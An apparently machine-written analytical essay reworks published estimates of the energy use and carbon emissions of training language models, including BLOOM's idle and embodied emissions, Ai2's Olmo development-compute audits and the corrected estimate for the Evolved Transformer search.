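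If this is what happened, removing the double count leaves 56.5 tons. The 50.5 tons is the better published figure, since its idle component follows directly from the measured 91 kW. The recalculated 43 tons is probably better still, because it doesn't rely on the GPUs' rated power.

### Does idle power belong to the run or the operator?

Luccioni and colleagues argue that the base load belongs in the run's total because training can't take place without the network and the rest of the infrastructure. Including it also avoids undercounting. If every user of the cluster reported only dynamic consumption, about 46% of the cluster's electricity would go unreported unless the operator reported it.

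The argument for leaving it with the operator is that Jean Zay would have been switched on anyway, so canceling the BLOOM run would have saved only the additional 109 kW, or 17.5 tons of emissions over the whole run. Both approaches are used in life-cycle assessment, the standard method for adding up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. An attributional assessment gives each product its share of existing emissions, while a consequential one estimates how much a decision changes emissions.

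The consequential figure suits a decision about one job on an existing cluster. It works less well for a run that occupies 48 servers for four months, because operators buy servers and keep them on to meet demand from such projects, and nobody else could use those servers during the run. A published footprint for the run should therefore include the base load of the reserved machines.

Servers that nobody has reserved are harder to assign to a training run, and two recent studies treat them differently. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) assessed Moshi, a speech model that the French laboratory Kyutai trained on rented machines. They left out unused servers, assuming that the cloud company had rented them to other customers, but counted the memory, fans and other constantly running parts of the servers that Moshi used.

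Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026), in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, studied a smaller language model trained on newer H100 GPUs at Jean Zay. They divided a year's emissions from the H100 section by the 11.39 million GPU-hours used, not the 12.75 million available, so users were assigned the emissions from unused hours. This gave 36.7 grams of CO2e per GPU-hour and 21.1 tons for Lucie. Dividing by the available hours would have given 32.7 grams and 18.8 tons, and assigned the remaining emissions to the operator.

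Either treatment can be reasonable if the study states which one it uses, but adding the operator's total to the users' totals would count the same electricity twice. The choice is clearer when servers are reserved for one project. BLOOM had spare servers on standby because one or two GPUs failed each week, and those servers' idle power should count toward BLOOM.

### Embodied emissions: 11.2 tons from borrowed figures

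Nvidia had not published a manufacturing footprint for the A100, so Luccioni and colleagues used an outside lower-bound estimate of 150 kg of CO2e per GPU. For the server without its GPUs, they took 2,500 kg from the manufacturer's data sheet for a similar model. The supercomputer's operator told them it replaced machines after six years and used them 85% of the time.

- Hours of use: 6 years × 8,760 hours × 0.85 = 44,676 hours
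- Servers: 2,500 kg ÷ 44,676 hours × 135,374 server-hours = 7.57 tons
- GPUs: 150 kg ÷ 44,676 hours × 1,082,990 GPU-hours = 3.64 tons

The assumed hours of use can change the result more than the choice of GPU figure. The Moshi study assumed a four-year life and 60% use, which would raise BLOOM's embodied emissions to 23.8 tons. The Lucie study spread the emissions from manufacturing computing nodes over ten years, because Jean Zay's machines move to lighter work after about six. Ten years at 85% use would lower BLOOM's figure to 6.7 tons.

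Data on the GPUs themselves have improved since then. *More than Carbon* (Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2025) took apart a 40 GB A100 and analyzed the materials in each group of parts. France's environment agency, ADEME, later extended that work to other cards. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) estimated a card's footprint from the area of its main chip, the size of its memory and a constant for everything else. In 2025, Nvidia published figures for boards carrying eight H100s or eight B200s, following an international standard for product footprints.

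| GPU | Source | Manufacturing footprint per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Assumption in the BLOOM study | 150 kg |
| A100, 40 GB | ADEME | 126 kg |
| A100, 40 GB | Morand and colleagues | 123 kg |
| H100 | Nvidia's *HGX H100 PCF Summary*, one-eighth of a board | 164 kg |
| H100 | Morand and colleagues | 225 kg |
| B200 | Nvidia's figure as listed by Climatiq, one-eighth of a board | 284 kg |

The two A100 estimates have similar totals, 126 and 123 kg, but divide the carbon differently between components. According to Morand and colleagues, about 90% of the carbon in the teardown estimate comes from the GPU chip and 10% from memory. In their own formula, 13% comes from the chip and 60% from memory. Memory also explains why their H100 figure is higher than Nvidia's. They attribute 176 kg to memory, which corresponds to 96 GB in their formula, but the H100s at Jean Zay have 80 GB. For 80 GB,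 the formula gives a total of about 197 kg.

BLOOM's A100s also had 80 GB, so the 40 GB figures may be too low for them. The formula also gives about 197 kg for the 80 GB version. Replacing the assumed 150 kg with 126 or 197 kg changes BLOOM's embodied total from 11.2 tons to 10.6 or 12.3 tons. The 150 kg assumption was therefore good enough, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from other sources.

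The servers account for two-thirds of the 11.2 tons, and their figure still comes from a different server model. *EcoServe* (2025), a study of systems for running trained models, likewise found that the host machines, excluding their GPUs, accounted for more than half of the embodied carbon. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025), which counts server manufacturing as part of embodied emissions, gives Google's figures for five versions of its TPU chips as 386 to 1,101 kg. The equivalent figure in the BLOOM calculation is 463 kg per GPU, including an eighth of a server.

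Luccioni and colleagues also left out network switches, cooling equipment and other infrastructure for lack of data, whereas Léobet and colleagues included storage, cooling and the power supply chain. The computing nodes made up only 39% of their annual manufacturing total, which also covers leaked refrigerant and diesel for emergency generators. At their rate of 17 grams per GPU-hour, BLOOM's embodied emissions would be about 18.5 tons, even though they assume the hardware lasts longer. This estimate is rough because it applies the newer H100 section's infrastructure to an A100 run.

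Manufacturing's share of emissions can also vary with what a study includes. It accounts for 22% of the 50.5 tons. Falk and colleagues found that electricity use caused 96% of the climate impact of training BLOOM, but they assessed the GPU card without its server. In the Lucie study, manufacturing, refrigerants and diesel together made up 46% of the total, partly because the study counted more equipment and partly because it used a lower carbon intensity for French electricity, 21.7 grams per kWh.

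### Smaller models, tests and evaluation

The final run was only part of BigScience's computing on Jean Zay. Luccioni and colleagues counted 3.46 million GPU-hours in all, including 2.2 million on older V100 GPUs. Their breakdown covers only dynamic consumption.

| Work | Energy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final BLOOM run | 433 MWh | 37% |
| Model with 104 billion parameters | 267 MWh | 23% |
| Model with 1 billion parameters | 159 MWh | 14% |
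| Model with 13 billion parameters | 87 MWh | 7% |
| Model with 6 billion parameters | 52 MWh | 4% |
| Other models | 64 MWh | 6% |
| Evaluation | 43 MWh | 4% |
| Data processing, benchmarking and other work | 58 MWh | 5% |
| Total | 1,163 MWh | 100% |

The project therefore used 2.7 times as much energy as its final run, and dynamic consumption alone caused 66.3 tons of emissions. BigScience also released some of the smaller models, which were useful products themselves. The 104-billion-parameter experiments served mainly as preparation. According to the *BLOOM* paper, training could not recover from numerical errors that occurred on the V100s. The team suspected the V100s' number format, and the format available on the A100s solved the problem.

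López-Rauhut and colleagues give the final run's share of GPU-hours, which is 31%. Its share of energy is higher, at 37%, because the A100s have a higher rated power than the V100s.

Luccioni and colleagues estimate that the whole project emitted 123.8 tons, including idle consumption and embodied emissions. This total doesn't quite follow from their other figures. Subtracting 66.3 tons for dynamic consumption and 35.9 tons for embodied emissions leaves 21.6 tons for idle consumption. If the ratio of idle to dynamic consumption were the same as in the final run, idle consumption would account for 39.2 tons and the project total would be about 141.

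Moshi's final training runs used less than 4% of that project's GPU-hours, a much smaller share than BLOOM's. López-Rauhut and colleagues had logs of 3,534 runs, whereas the BLOOM figures cover only work on one supercomputer. The novelty of the work also affected the share. Final training took 15.5% of the computing for Moshi's fairly standard language model, but only 3.9% for the main training stage of its speech model, where the researchers had less earlier work to guide them. Across the project, design and tuning used 71% of the GPU-hours, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and ablations and safety analyses 11%.

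## Olmo: the energy used before the final training run

The BLOOM project used 2.7 times as much energy as its final training run. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, has made similar counts for several generations of its own language models, called OLMo and, since version 3, Olmo. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) covered models with up to 13 billion parameters, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (May 2026) covered Olmo 3. Jacob Morrison led both studies, and Emma Strubell, who had earlier analyzed the LISA job log, worked on both.

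According to the second audit, development grew from about 50% of all computing to 82.2%, and total emissions grew roughly eightfold. The 82.2% can be calculated from the published tables, but the 50% originally measured something else, and much of the growth in emissions comes from a change of method.

### The 2025 audit: 813 development runs

Morrison and colleagues counted 813 development runs, which took 680,000 GPU-hours, used 459 MWh and emitted 159 tons of CO2e. The final runs used 913 MWh and emitted 312 tons. Manufacturing the hardware added 22 tons, bringing total emissions to 493 tons.

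Ai2 used the development runs to test hyperparameters, data mixtures and ways to set a model's initial parameters. Some of the runs were scaling-law experiments, in which researchers train small models to predict how a larger one will perform. The published table leaves out the row for models with 1 billion parameters, but subtracting the other rows from the totals gives the missing figures.

| Model size | Runs | GPU-hours | Energy | Energy per run |
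|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion parameters | 20 | 29,000 | 19 MWh | 0.95 MWh |
| 1 billion (by subtraction) | 227 | 164,000 | 109 MWh | 0.48 MWh |
| 7 billion | 375 | 269,000 | 196 MWh | 0.52 MWh |
| 13 billion | 156 | 191,000 | 116 MWh | 0.74 MWh |
| 7 billion, using 1 billion at a time | 35 | 27,000 | 19 MWh | 0.54 MWh |

Neither a model's size nor the energy used in its final training run reliably predicts the energy used in a development run. The smallest models used the most energy per development run. Training OLMo 2 7B took 157 MWh, as much as 300 average development runs at that size. Multiplying 375 development runs by 157 MWh would therefore overestimate their energy use 300-fold.

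Ai2 had better power data than the LISA and BLOOM studies. For each run, it logged the power of the GPUs in one server at sub-second intervals and multiplied the result by the number of servers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on two of the models, gives the interval as 25 milliseconds. Logging that often adds little, because Yang and colleagues found that the H100's sensor updates only every 100 milliseconds. The larger uncertainty is whether the logged server was representative of the others in its run, which numbered up to 127. The readings also cover only the GPUs, so Morrison and colleagues call their estimates a lower bound.

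The 13-billion-parameter entries are inconsistent. The 116 MWh for development works out to 607 watts per GPU, which matches the 7-billion row once that row's PUE of 1.2 is removed, so the 116 MWh seems to exclude PUE, while the other rows include it. For the final run, the audit gives 230 MWh, while *2 OLMo 2 Furious* gives 257 MWh before PUE. Dividing 257 by the data center's PUE of 1.12 gives 230, so one of the papers probably applied PUE the wrong way or once too often. The run emitted 90 or 101 tons, depending on which figure is right, a difference of about 2% of the audit's total.

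### Olmo 3: development by stage

Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each size has an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out long reasoning first. Ai2 trained them in several stages:

- **Pretraining** teaches the model to predict text, here from 6 trillion tokens.
- **Mid-training** continues on a smaller set of selected data. The audit groups it with experiments on data mixtures and with training on longer texts.
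- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to imitate example answers.
- **Direct preference optimization (DPO)** uses pairs of better and worse answers.
- **Reinforcement learning (RL)** has the model write its own answers, which a program checks, and then adjusts the parameters to make correct answers more likely. One group of GPUs generates the answers and another does the training.

The second audit counted 8.34 million GPU-hours on Ai2's H100s, of which 6.85 million went to development.

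| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 97.5% |
| SFT | 300,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% |
| DPO | 67,000 | 1,900 | 97.1% |
| RL, training GPUs | 503,000 | 36,000 | 92.9% |
| RL, generating GPUs | 910,000 | 80,000 | 91.3% |
| Total | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 82.2% |

A stage can have a high development share and still use little computing for development. DPO has the second-highest share, but its experiments took only 1% of the development hours, compared with 41% for pretraining, which has the lowest share.

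*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* attributes the increase since the first audit to the number of stages, each of which needs its own experiments. The table only partly supports this. The development share was already 68.5% for pretraining alone, and mid-training and data mixing raised it far more than the later stages did. Without SFT, DPO and RL, it would still be 79.5%.

The settings listed in a technical report can understate the computing used before the final run. For OLMo 2, Ai2 listed three learning rates tested in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for the 7-billion-parameter model and five for the 13-billion one. If all the trials had been equally long, the two selected runs would have used about a quarter of the SFT computing. In Olmo 3, the final SFT runs used 7% of it. The two generations aren't directly comparable, but a list of hyperparameters leaves out failed runs and experiments with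 data.

The audit's full total also includes hardware manufacturing and synthetic data, which is training text written by existing models. The paper doesn't list the energy used for development or synthetic data, so the figures below are their emissions divided by the paper's carbon intensity of 0.332 kg per kWh.

| | Energy | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs | 1,947 MWh | 647 t |
| Development | About 8,300 MWh | 2,757 t |
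| Synthetic data | About 2,030 MWh | 675 t |
| Hardware manufacturing | Not counted | 172 t |
| Total | About 12.3 GWh | 4,251 t |

### Putting the two development shares on one basis

In the 2025 audit, development used 50% as much energy as the final training runs (459 ÷ 913 MWh). The second audit treats the 50% as a share of the total and says the earlier development used about as much energy as final training. Development actually accounted for 33% of the total energy (459 ÷ 1,372 MWh) and 34% of operational emissions.

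Development accounted for 41% of the 1.65 million GPU-hours in the first audit, a larger share than its share of energy. The GPU-hour total probably excludes two models from the first OLMo generation that the energy total includes. Subtracting development leaves 970,000 GPU-hours for the final runs. If those hours had used all 913 MWh, each GPU would have averaged more than 780 watts after dividing by a PUE of 1.2, but an H100 draws at most 700. One of the two models trained on LUMI, a supercomputer that runs on hydroelectric power, and the carbon intensity listed for the other doesn't match either of Ai2's clusters. Without the 263 MWh for those models, the average falls to a plausible 600 watts or so, and development's share of energy rises to 41%, the same as its share of GPU-hours.

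The audits also define a final run differently. The 2025 audit included six unreleased models that Ai2 had trained for internal experiments, while the Olmo 3 list contains only runs behind the released models. The six models used 84 MWh, or about 117,000 GPU-hours at 600 watts. Counting them as development raises development's share of GPU-hours to about 48%.

| Measure | 2025 audit | Olmo 3 audit |
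|---|---|---|
| Development energy ÷ final-run energy | 0.50 | About 4.2 |
| Development share of energy | 33% | 81% |
| Development share of GPU-hours | 41% | 82% |
| The same, with unreleased models as development | About 48% | 82% |

The last row is the fairest comparison, although it relies on an assumed power for the unreleased models. The second audit's "from 50% to 82%" is therefore close to the right answer, but only because its mistaken denominator happens to offset the two differences in coverage. The change was large on any basis. For every GPU-hour in a final run, Ai2 used about 0.9 GPU-hours for development in the first audit and 4.6 in the second.

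### The 1.74 factor for server overhead

Operational emissions were 471 tons in the first audit and 4,079 tons in the second, 8.7 times as much. But only the second audit applied the factor of 1.74 for server overhead. Without it, the second total would be 2,344 tons, 5.0 times the first. Applying the factor to both audits gives the same ratio and raises the first total to 820 tons. GPU-hours on Ai2's own clusters also grew about fivefold, from 1.65 million to 8.34 million.

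Including the overhead improves the estimate, but the value of 1.74 is uncertain. Epoch AI calculated it for a different purpose, to estimate how large data centers divide their power at peak operation. The factor's two parts, 1.53 for the server and 1.14 for other equipment, come from specifications for Nvidia's GB200 systems, a newer generation than the H100s that trained Olmo 3.

Measurements of H100 servers allow a rough check of Epoch AI's server overhead of 1.53. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty*, analyzed power readings from servers with eight H100s. The servers averaged 7.7 to 7.8 kW in two long language-model runs. During Olmo 3's pretraining, eight GPUs together averaged 5.0 to 5.2 kW. If the GPUs in the metered servers drew about as much, each server used roughly 1.5 times as much power as its GPUs,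 close to Epoch AI's figure.

The additional 1.14 is harder to confirm. One of the two metered runs used 64 servers, and its 7.7 kW already includes a share of the network between them, so 1.74 could be about 15% too high for pretraining, unless storage and management machines made up the difference. With an overhead of 1.5, the Olmo 3 project's operational emissions would be about 3,500 tons.

As in the tracker tests, a constant factor works less well for lightly used GPUs. In one RL run, the training GPUs averaged 129 watts each, or 1.03 kW for eight. Multiplying by 1.53 gives 1.58 kW for the server, but Newkirk and colleagues used a measured value of 1.8 kW for an idle server. This has little effect on the Olmo 3 total because the RL training GPUs used only a few percent of the energy.

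The same measurements show how inaccurate a static estimate based on rated power can be. Nvidia rates the whole server at 10.2 kW, about a third more than it drew in the two language-model runs. Across their tests, Newkirk and colleagues found errors of 27–37% when they used rated power. A curve they fitted to the amount of computation per server had an average error of 11.4%.

### Frontier's emissions, calculated with figures from Texas

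Ai2 generated the synthetic data on Frontier, a US government supercomputer in Tennessee with AMD GPUs. The audit gives the emissions as 675 tons without showing the calculation, but its other numbers reproduce it:

4,866,064 GPU-hours × 0.2 kW × 1.74 × 1.2 × 0.332 kg/kWh = 674,647 kg

Only the first two numbers describe Frontier. The PUE of 1.2 and the carbon intensity of 0.332 are for Ai2's main cluster in Texas, and the 1.74 comes from Nvidia equipment. The GPU energy of 973 MWh is the most reliable part of the estimate, but it still depends on a single average power of 200 watts.

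Large supercomputers can have a PUE below 1.2. A PUE of 1.05, for example, would reduce the estimate to 590 tons. Using the 2023 US average carbon intensity instead of the Texas value would raise the estimate to about 710 tons. Neither alternative was measured at Frontier, but the borrowed numbers could make the estimate too high or too low. Synthetic data accounts for a sixth of the project's operational emissions, so a 20% error in this estimate would change the operational total by about 3%.

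The audit leaves these hours out of the 82.2%, partly because they aren't comparable with H100 hours. Each AMD chip contains two processors, which Ai2 counted as separate GPUs. Energy figures are easier to combine, and counting synthetic data as development raises the development share of operational energy from 81% to 84%.

### Why one average power misleads

Morrison and colleagues plotted GPU power at the start of OLMo 2 7B's training. While the model trained, the GPUs averaged more than 600 watts, or over 85% of the H100's maximum. Whenever the program saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can resume, power fell to just over 100 watts, or about 15% of the maximum.

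A reading from a few training steps would miss those drops. The true average would be about 4% below the power during training if saving took 5% of the time, and about 17% below if it took 20%. Logging the whole run, as Ai2 did, avoids the problem.

Differences between stages are much larger. Each average below is the stage's energy in the Olmo 3 audit divided by its GPU-hours and by the combined overhead of 2.088 (1.74 × 1.2). The last three rows are for the Think models.

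| Stage | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 620 W | 650 W |
| Mid-training | 500 W | 670 W |
| Training on longer texts | 350 W | 540 W |
| SFT on reasoning examples | 580 W | 660 W |
| DPO | 320 W | 360 W |
| RL, training GPUs | 220 W | 210 W |
| RL, generating GPUs | 600 W | 600 W |

The training GPUs drew so little power during RL because they spent about 75% of the time waiting for answers. The Think models' answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens and took far longer to generate than to train on. For the Instruct models, whose training GPUs drew only 129 to 159 watts, using the pretraining average would overstate those GPUs' energy use by a factor of four or five.

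Using one average power figure would also distort comparisons between models. The last stages of training took 13.5 times as many GPU-hours for the 32-billion-parameter Think model as for the Instruct model, but 17 times as much energy. A larger share of the Think model's hours went to generation, during which GPUs draw more power. Applying 620 watts to every hour would overestimate the energy by 27% for Think and 63% for Instruct.

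The figure of 600 watts for each GPU generating answers was probably an assumption. All four final RL runs work out to almost exactly 600 watts, although the wattage in every other stage varies between models, and the paper calls the value an estimate. At 600 watts, generating answers used about 1,140 MWh, or 9% of the project's energy. If the GPUs had drawn 500 watts instead, the project's total would fall by less than 2%, and the Think model would still have used 16.6 times as much energy as Instruct in those last stages.

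A training run that draws less power can still use more energy if it takes longer. Newkirk and colleagues' data include two training runs for an image classifier on the same server. With batches of 512 images, the server averaged 4.6 kW for 26.8 hours and used 123 kWh. With batches of 4,096, it averaged 5.8 kW but finished in 5.25 hours, using 30 kWh.

Researchers without their own power logs can sometimes do better than using a single average power figure. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, released power readings taken every 0.1 seconds while H100s trained, fine-tuned and ran models. Researchers could use the profile closest to each stage of their own project, although none will match their software and settings exactly.

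### Evidence from company spending

Ai2 is only one laboratory, and it publishes far more about its work than most commercial developers do. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) looked for the same pattern in company finances. They compared three companies' spending on R&D computing with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models.

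| Company | Spending period | Research computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The spending figures for Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese companies, come from the documents they filed before selling shares to the public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs. For each model, they calculated GPU-hours from the number of arithmetic operations, assuming that the GPUs ran at 15–35% of their peak speed in most training, and multiplied those hours by $1.50 to $3.00. They matched each period of spending to models released about three months later.

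The individual shares are therefore uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the company's share to 12.2%, with a range of 6.4% to 23.5%, though this removes them only from the cost of final runs, not from the research budget. The article also gives two ranges for GPU speed in reinforcement learning, 5–20% of the peak in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix, and halving the assumed speed doubles the estimated cost.

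*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* presents these results as independent support for its finding that development took 82.2% of Olmo 3's GPU-hours and final runs took 17.8%. The results support the general conclusion that final runs are a minority of research computing, including at companies with far larger budgets, but they can't confirm the exact percentage. The companies' totals include synthetic data, basic research and models they never released, so they cover more than Ai2's development hours.

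Spending is also an imperfect measure of energy use, because a rented GPU costs the same whether it is idle or working but draws less power when idle. If development GPUs are idle more often than those in final runs, as Denain and Wu expect, development's share of energy will be smaller than its share of spending. The effect was slight for Olmo 3, where development GPUs averaged about 580 watts and those in final runs about 630. Nobody outside the three companies can check whether the effect was also slight for them.

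Smaller projects vary as well. *LinMix* (2026), a paper on choosing mixtures of training data, puts its reported experiments at 34,000 GPU-hours and the whole project at about 51,000, including preliminary work and failed jobs. Training the more than 7,000 small models in the reported experiments took about 6,600 GPU-hours in total. Ten runs of a 4-billion-parameter model took 17,000.

Many developers still publish only the GPU-hours used to train the released model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 GPU-hours and states that this excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and ablations. If development took the same share of the total as it did for Olmo 3, the whole project would have used about 300,000 GPU-hours. Multiplying the published figure by BLOOM's factor of 2.7 instead would give about 144,000.

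## The Evolved Transformer search: an estimate 88 times too high

The estimates for LISA, BLOOM and Olmo came from people with access to the projects' own records. In their 2019 paper, Strubell and colleagues also estimated that a search at Google for a better neural network design had emitted 284 metric tons of CO2e, but they had only another group's published description of the search. Two years later, Patterson and colleagues put the search's emissions at 3.2 tons. By then the higher figure had spread through the press as the claim that training one AI model emits as much carbon as five cars.

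### 15,000 candidates and 979 million steps

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) describes a December 2018 search for an improved version of the Transformer, the network design behind most language models. The search software evolved the design by keeping a population of 100 designs. It drew 30 at random and copied the best of them with a few random changes. It trained this new candidate to translate English into German, scored it and added it to the population. Then it drew another 30 and removed the worst of them.

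Fully training a standard Transformer took about 300,000 steps, or 10 hours on one of Google's TPU v2 chips. To avoid spending that long on poor candidates, So and colleagues ended training early for any candidate that missed either of two hurdles, each set at the average score of earlier candidates.

| Candidates | Steps for every candidate | Extra steps after the first hurdle | Extra steps after the second hurdle |
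|---|---|---|---|
| First 5,000 | 60,000 | None | None |
| Next 5,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | None |
| Last 5,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |

More than 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates did not pass the first hurdle. If all 15,000 completed their first 60,000 steps, those steps account for 900 million of the search's 979 million. Training every candidate for 240,000 steps would have taken 3.6 billion steps.

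So and colleagues then trained the best 20 candidates for 300,000 steps each and named the winner the Evolved Transformer. These 6 million steps added 0.6% to the total, and neither the 2019 estimate nor the correction includes them.

Each step of the search also took much less computation than a step of full-size training. The search used the "base" Transformer, which has 65 million parameters, rather than the "big" one, which has 213 million. Each candidate trained on one chip, which processed 4,096 tokens per step. The big model is usually trained on eight GPUs, which together process about 33,000 tokens per step. Patterson and colleagues call the search's smaller job a proxy task, because it stands in for the full-size job. Researchers compare designs on the proxy task and scale up only the best one.

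### The 2019 estimate, line by line

Strubell and colleagues modeled the search as if it had run on Nvidia P100 GPUs in an average US data center. They took the training speed from the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step, eight P100s | 84 hours ÷ 300,000 steps | 0.00028 hours, or about 1 second |
| Time for the search | 979,000,000 steps × 0.00028 hours | 274,120 hours |
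| Energy, with a PUE of 1.58 | 274,120 hours × 1.51543 kW × 1.58 | 656,347 kWh |
| Emissions | 656,347 kWh × 0.954 lb per kWh | 626,155 lb (284 t) |

The mistake is in the first line, which uses the 84 hours it took to train the big model on eight GPUs, although the search trained base-size models on one chip each. The two jobs are easy to confuse because a full training run lasts 300,000 steps in both papers. The step count is correct, so early stopping did not cause the error.

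### Where the factor of 88 came from

Patterson and colleagues corrected the estimate in two stages. They first corrected the job but kept the P100s and the average data center. The 2017 paper gives 12 hours per 100,000 steps for the base model on eight P100s, or 0.00012 hours per step. One P100 with an eighth of the batch should take about as long per step, since the eight GPUs run in parallel. The search would then have needed 117,480 GPU-hours instead of 2.19 million and emitted 15.2 tons.

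In the second stage, they replaced the hypothetical equipment with Google's own. The table applies their changes one at a time.

| Change | Estimate divided by | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 estimate | | 284 t |
| One chip per candidate instead of eight | 8 | 35.5 t |
| Base-size model instead of big | 2.33 | 15.2 t |
| TPU v2 speed instead of P100 speed | 3.60 | 4.2 t |
| 208 watts per chip instead of 189 | 0.91 | 4.6 t |
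| PUE of 1.10 instead of 1.58 | 1.44 | 3.2 t |
| Georgia's grid instead of the US average | 1.004 | 3.2 t |

The first two changes multiply to 18.7 and the other four to 4.7, and the product of the two is 88. Google's faster chips account for most of the 4.7. The electricity made almost no difference, because power at the Georgia data center was about as carbon-intensive as the US average.

The corrected total covers only the main search. Before that search, So and colleagues tested their method in six setups, running each one three times. Four setups used up to 446 million steps per run, and the fifth, the proposed method, averaged 422 million. The sixth, which started from random designs, has no published step count, but 6,000 candidates with at least 30,000 steps each would need at least 180 million steps per run. These preliminary searches took roughly 7 to 8 billion steps in total, at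 least seven times as many as the main search. If emissions per step were the same, the main and preliminary searches together emitted about 27 to 30 tons. That is about a tenth of the 2019 estimate, which covered only the main search.

### The TPU row in the 2019 table

Strubell and colleagues' table has a second row for the same search, listing 32,623 hours on a single TPU v2. They calculated this from the correct figure of 10 hours per 300,000 steps. That calculation actually gives 32,633 hours, the number Patterson and colleagues later used. The row includes a rental price but no emissions, because the chip's power draw was not public.

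With the 208 watts that Google later disclosed, and the 2019 paper's own PUE and carbon intensity, the missing entry would have been:

32,623 hours × 0.208 kW × 1.58 × 0.954 lb/kWh = 10,228 lb, or 4.6 tons

Even a poor guess at the chips' power would have given a much closer estimate than the P100 calculation. Assuming 1,000 watts per chip, almost five times the real figure, would have put the search's emissions at 22 tons.

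The two rows were also too far apart to be consistent. One lists 2.19 million GPU-hours and the other 32,623 TPU-hours, a 67-fold difference between chips of the same generation. When Patterson and colleagues trained the big Transformer on both chips, the TPU was only 4.3 times faster. The rows differed mainly because the GPU figure was for full-size training and the TPU figure was for the stand-in.

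The 2019 paper takes the search's cost and its headline emissions from different rows, so quoting them together mixes two calculations. The cost given in its text, at least $150,000, comes from the TPU row. The emissions come from the GPU row, where the cost is $0.9 million to $3.2 million. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) repeats the $150,000 figure, which comes from the row with the right hours.

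The corrected total of 32,633 hours may not be a measurement either. Patterson and colleagues write that they had exact training times for Google's models, but the step count and the rounded 10 hours give exactly this total. Candidates that ran slower or faster than the standard Transformer would change the true total. The 208 watts, however, was measured while the search's program ran on a TPU.

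### 189 or 296 watts for a P100

The two groups also disagree about how much power a P100 uses. Strubell and colleagues' figure for eight GPUs works out to 189 watts each, including a share of the host. Patterson and colleagues measured 296 watts per GPU for the big Transformer, including everything in the rack, such as fans, power supplies and the network switch.

Patterson and colleagues suggest that Nvidia's software might have caused the gap by sampling power only once a minute. That seems unlikely to explain much, because a day of training would still provide about 1,440 readings. The choice of GPU and the equipment left out of the readings are better explanations. Strubell and colleagues measured a single Titan X, not a P100, and scaled the readings up to eight GPUs. As with LISA, their sensor readings left out fans and power-supply losses. CarbonTracker, which reads the same kinds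 of sensors, recorded 64% of the wall meter's total in the denoiser test, and 189 watts is also 64% of 296. The match is partly a coincidence, because the denoiser server was lightly loaded, but a shortfall of that size is realistic.

However, the 296 watts may be too high for the search. Patterson and colleagues report that P100s averaged 271 watts across three jobs: the big Transformer (296 watts), a medium-size Evolved Transformer (271 watts), and the search. If that average is right, the search drew about 246 watts.

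| Power per P100 | Search on P100s, right job | 2019 calculation, wrong job |
|---|---|---|
| 189 W | 15.2 t | 284 t |
| 246 W | 19.8 t | 369 t |
| 296 W | 23.8 t | 444 t |

A higher P100 power would have made the 2019 estimate less accurate, because the low reading offset a small part of the error in the hours. The dispute does not affect the 3.2-ton figure, since Google ran the search on TPUs.

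### What the estimators could have known

The details that Strubell and colleagues needed were public but hard to put together, because they were scattered across So and colleagues' paper. The model size and the use of one chip are in the discussion of search methods, the batch size is in a description of the data, and the step count is in the results. Patterson's group, which included So and both coauthors, agreed that this made the emissions difficult to work out.

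Even a careful reader of the search paper could reasonably have assumed that the search used full-size training. So and colleagues wrote that they found no proxy task that predicted full performance well enough, and therefore searched directly on the translation task. By "proxy" they meant less data or much shorter training. The search did use a smaller model and batch, which Patterson and colleagues later also called a proxy.

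The batch size was even harder to find. In a February 2019 preprint, So and colleagues gave it as about 870,000 tokens. The later conference version gives the figure of 4,096 per chip. It isn't clear which version Strubell and colleagues used. But both versions state that the search trained base-size models on single chips, and Strubell and colleagues cite the 10-hour figure from that same sentence.

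It is also unfair to call the whole factor of 88 a mistake. Strubell and colleagues stated that they were assuming average US conditions, and they had no access to Google's data. Under that assumption, their estimate was 18.7 times too high. The remaining factor of 4.7 is the difference between the data center they assumed and the one Google used, and it matters only to someone who wants the emissions of the search Google actually ran.

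The correction came from Google, which has an interest in a low number. Outsiders can check the factor of 18.7 using the published papers, and they can also check the TPU's speed and Google's PUE. They have to trust Google for the chip's power draw of 208 watts and the carbon intensity in the month of the search. Those two figures leave little room for a large error. Using the chip's rated power, which Google gives as 280 watts, would raise the total only to 4.3 tons.

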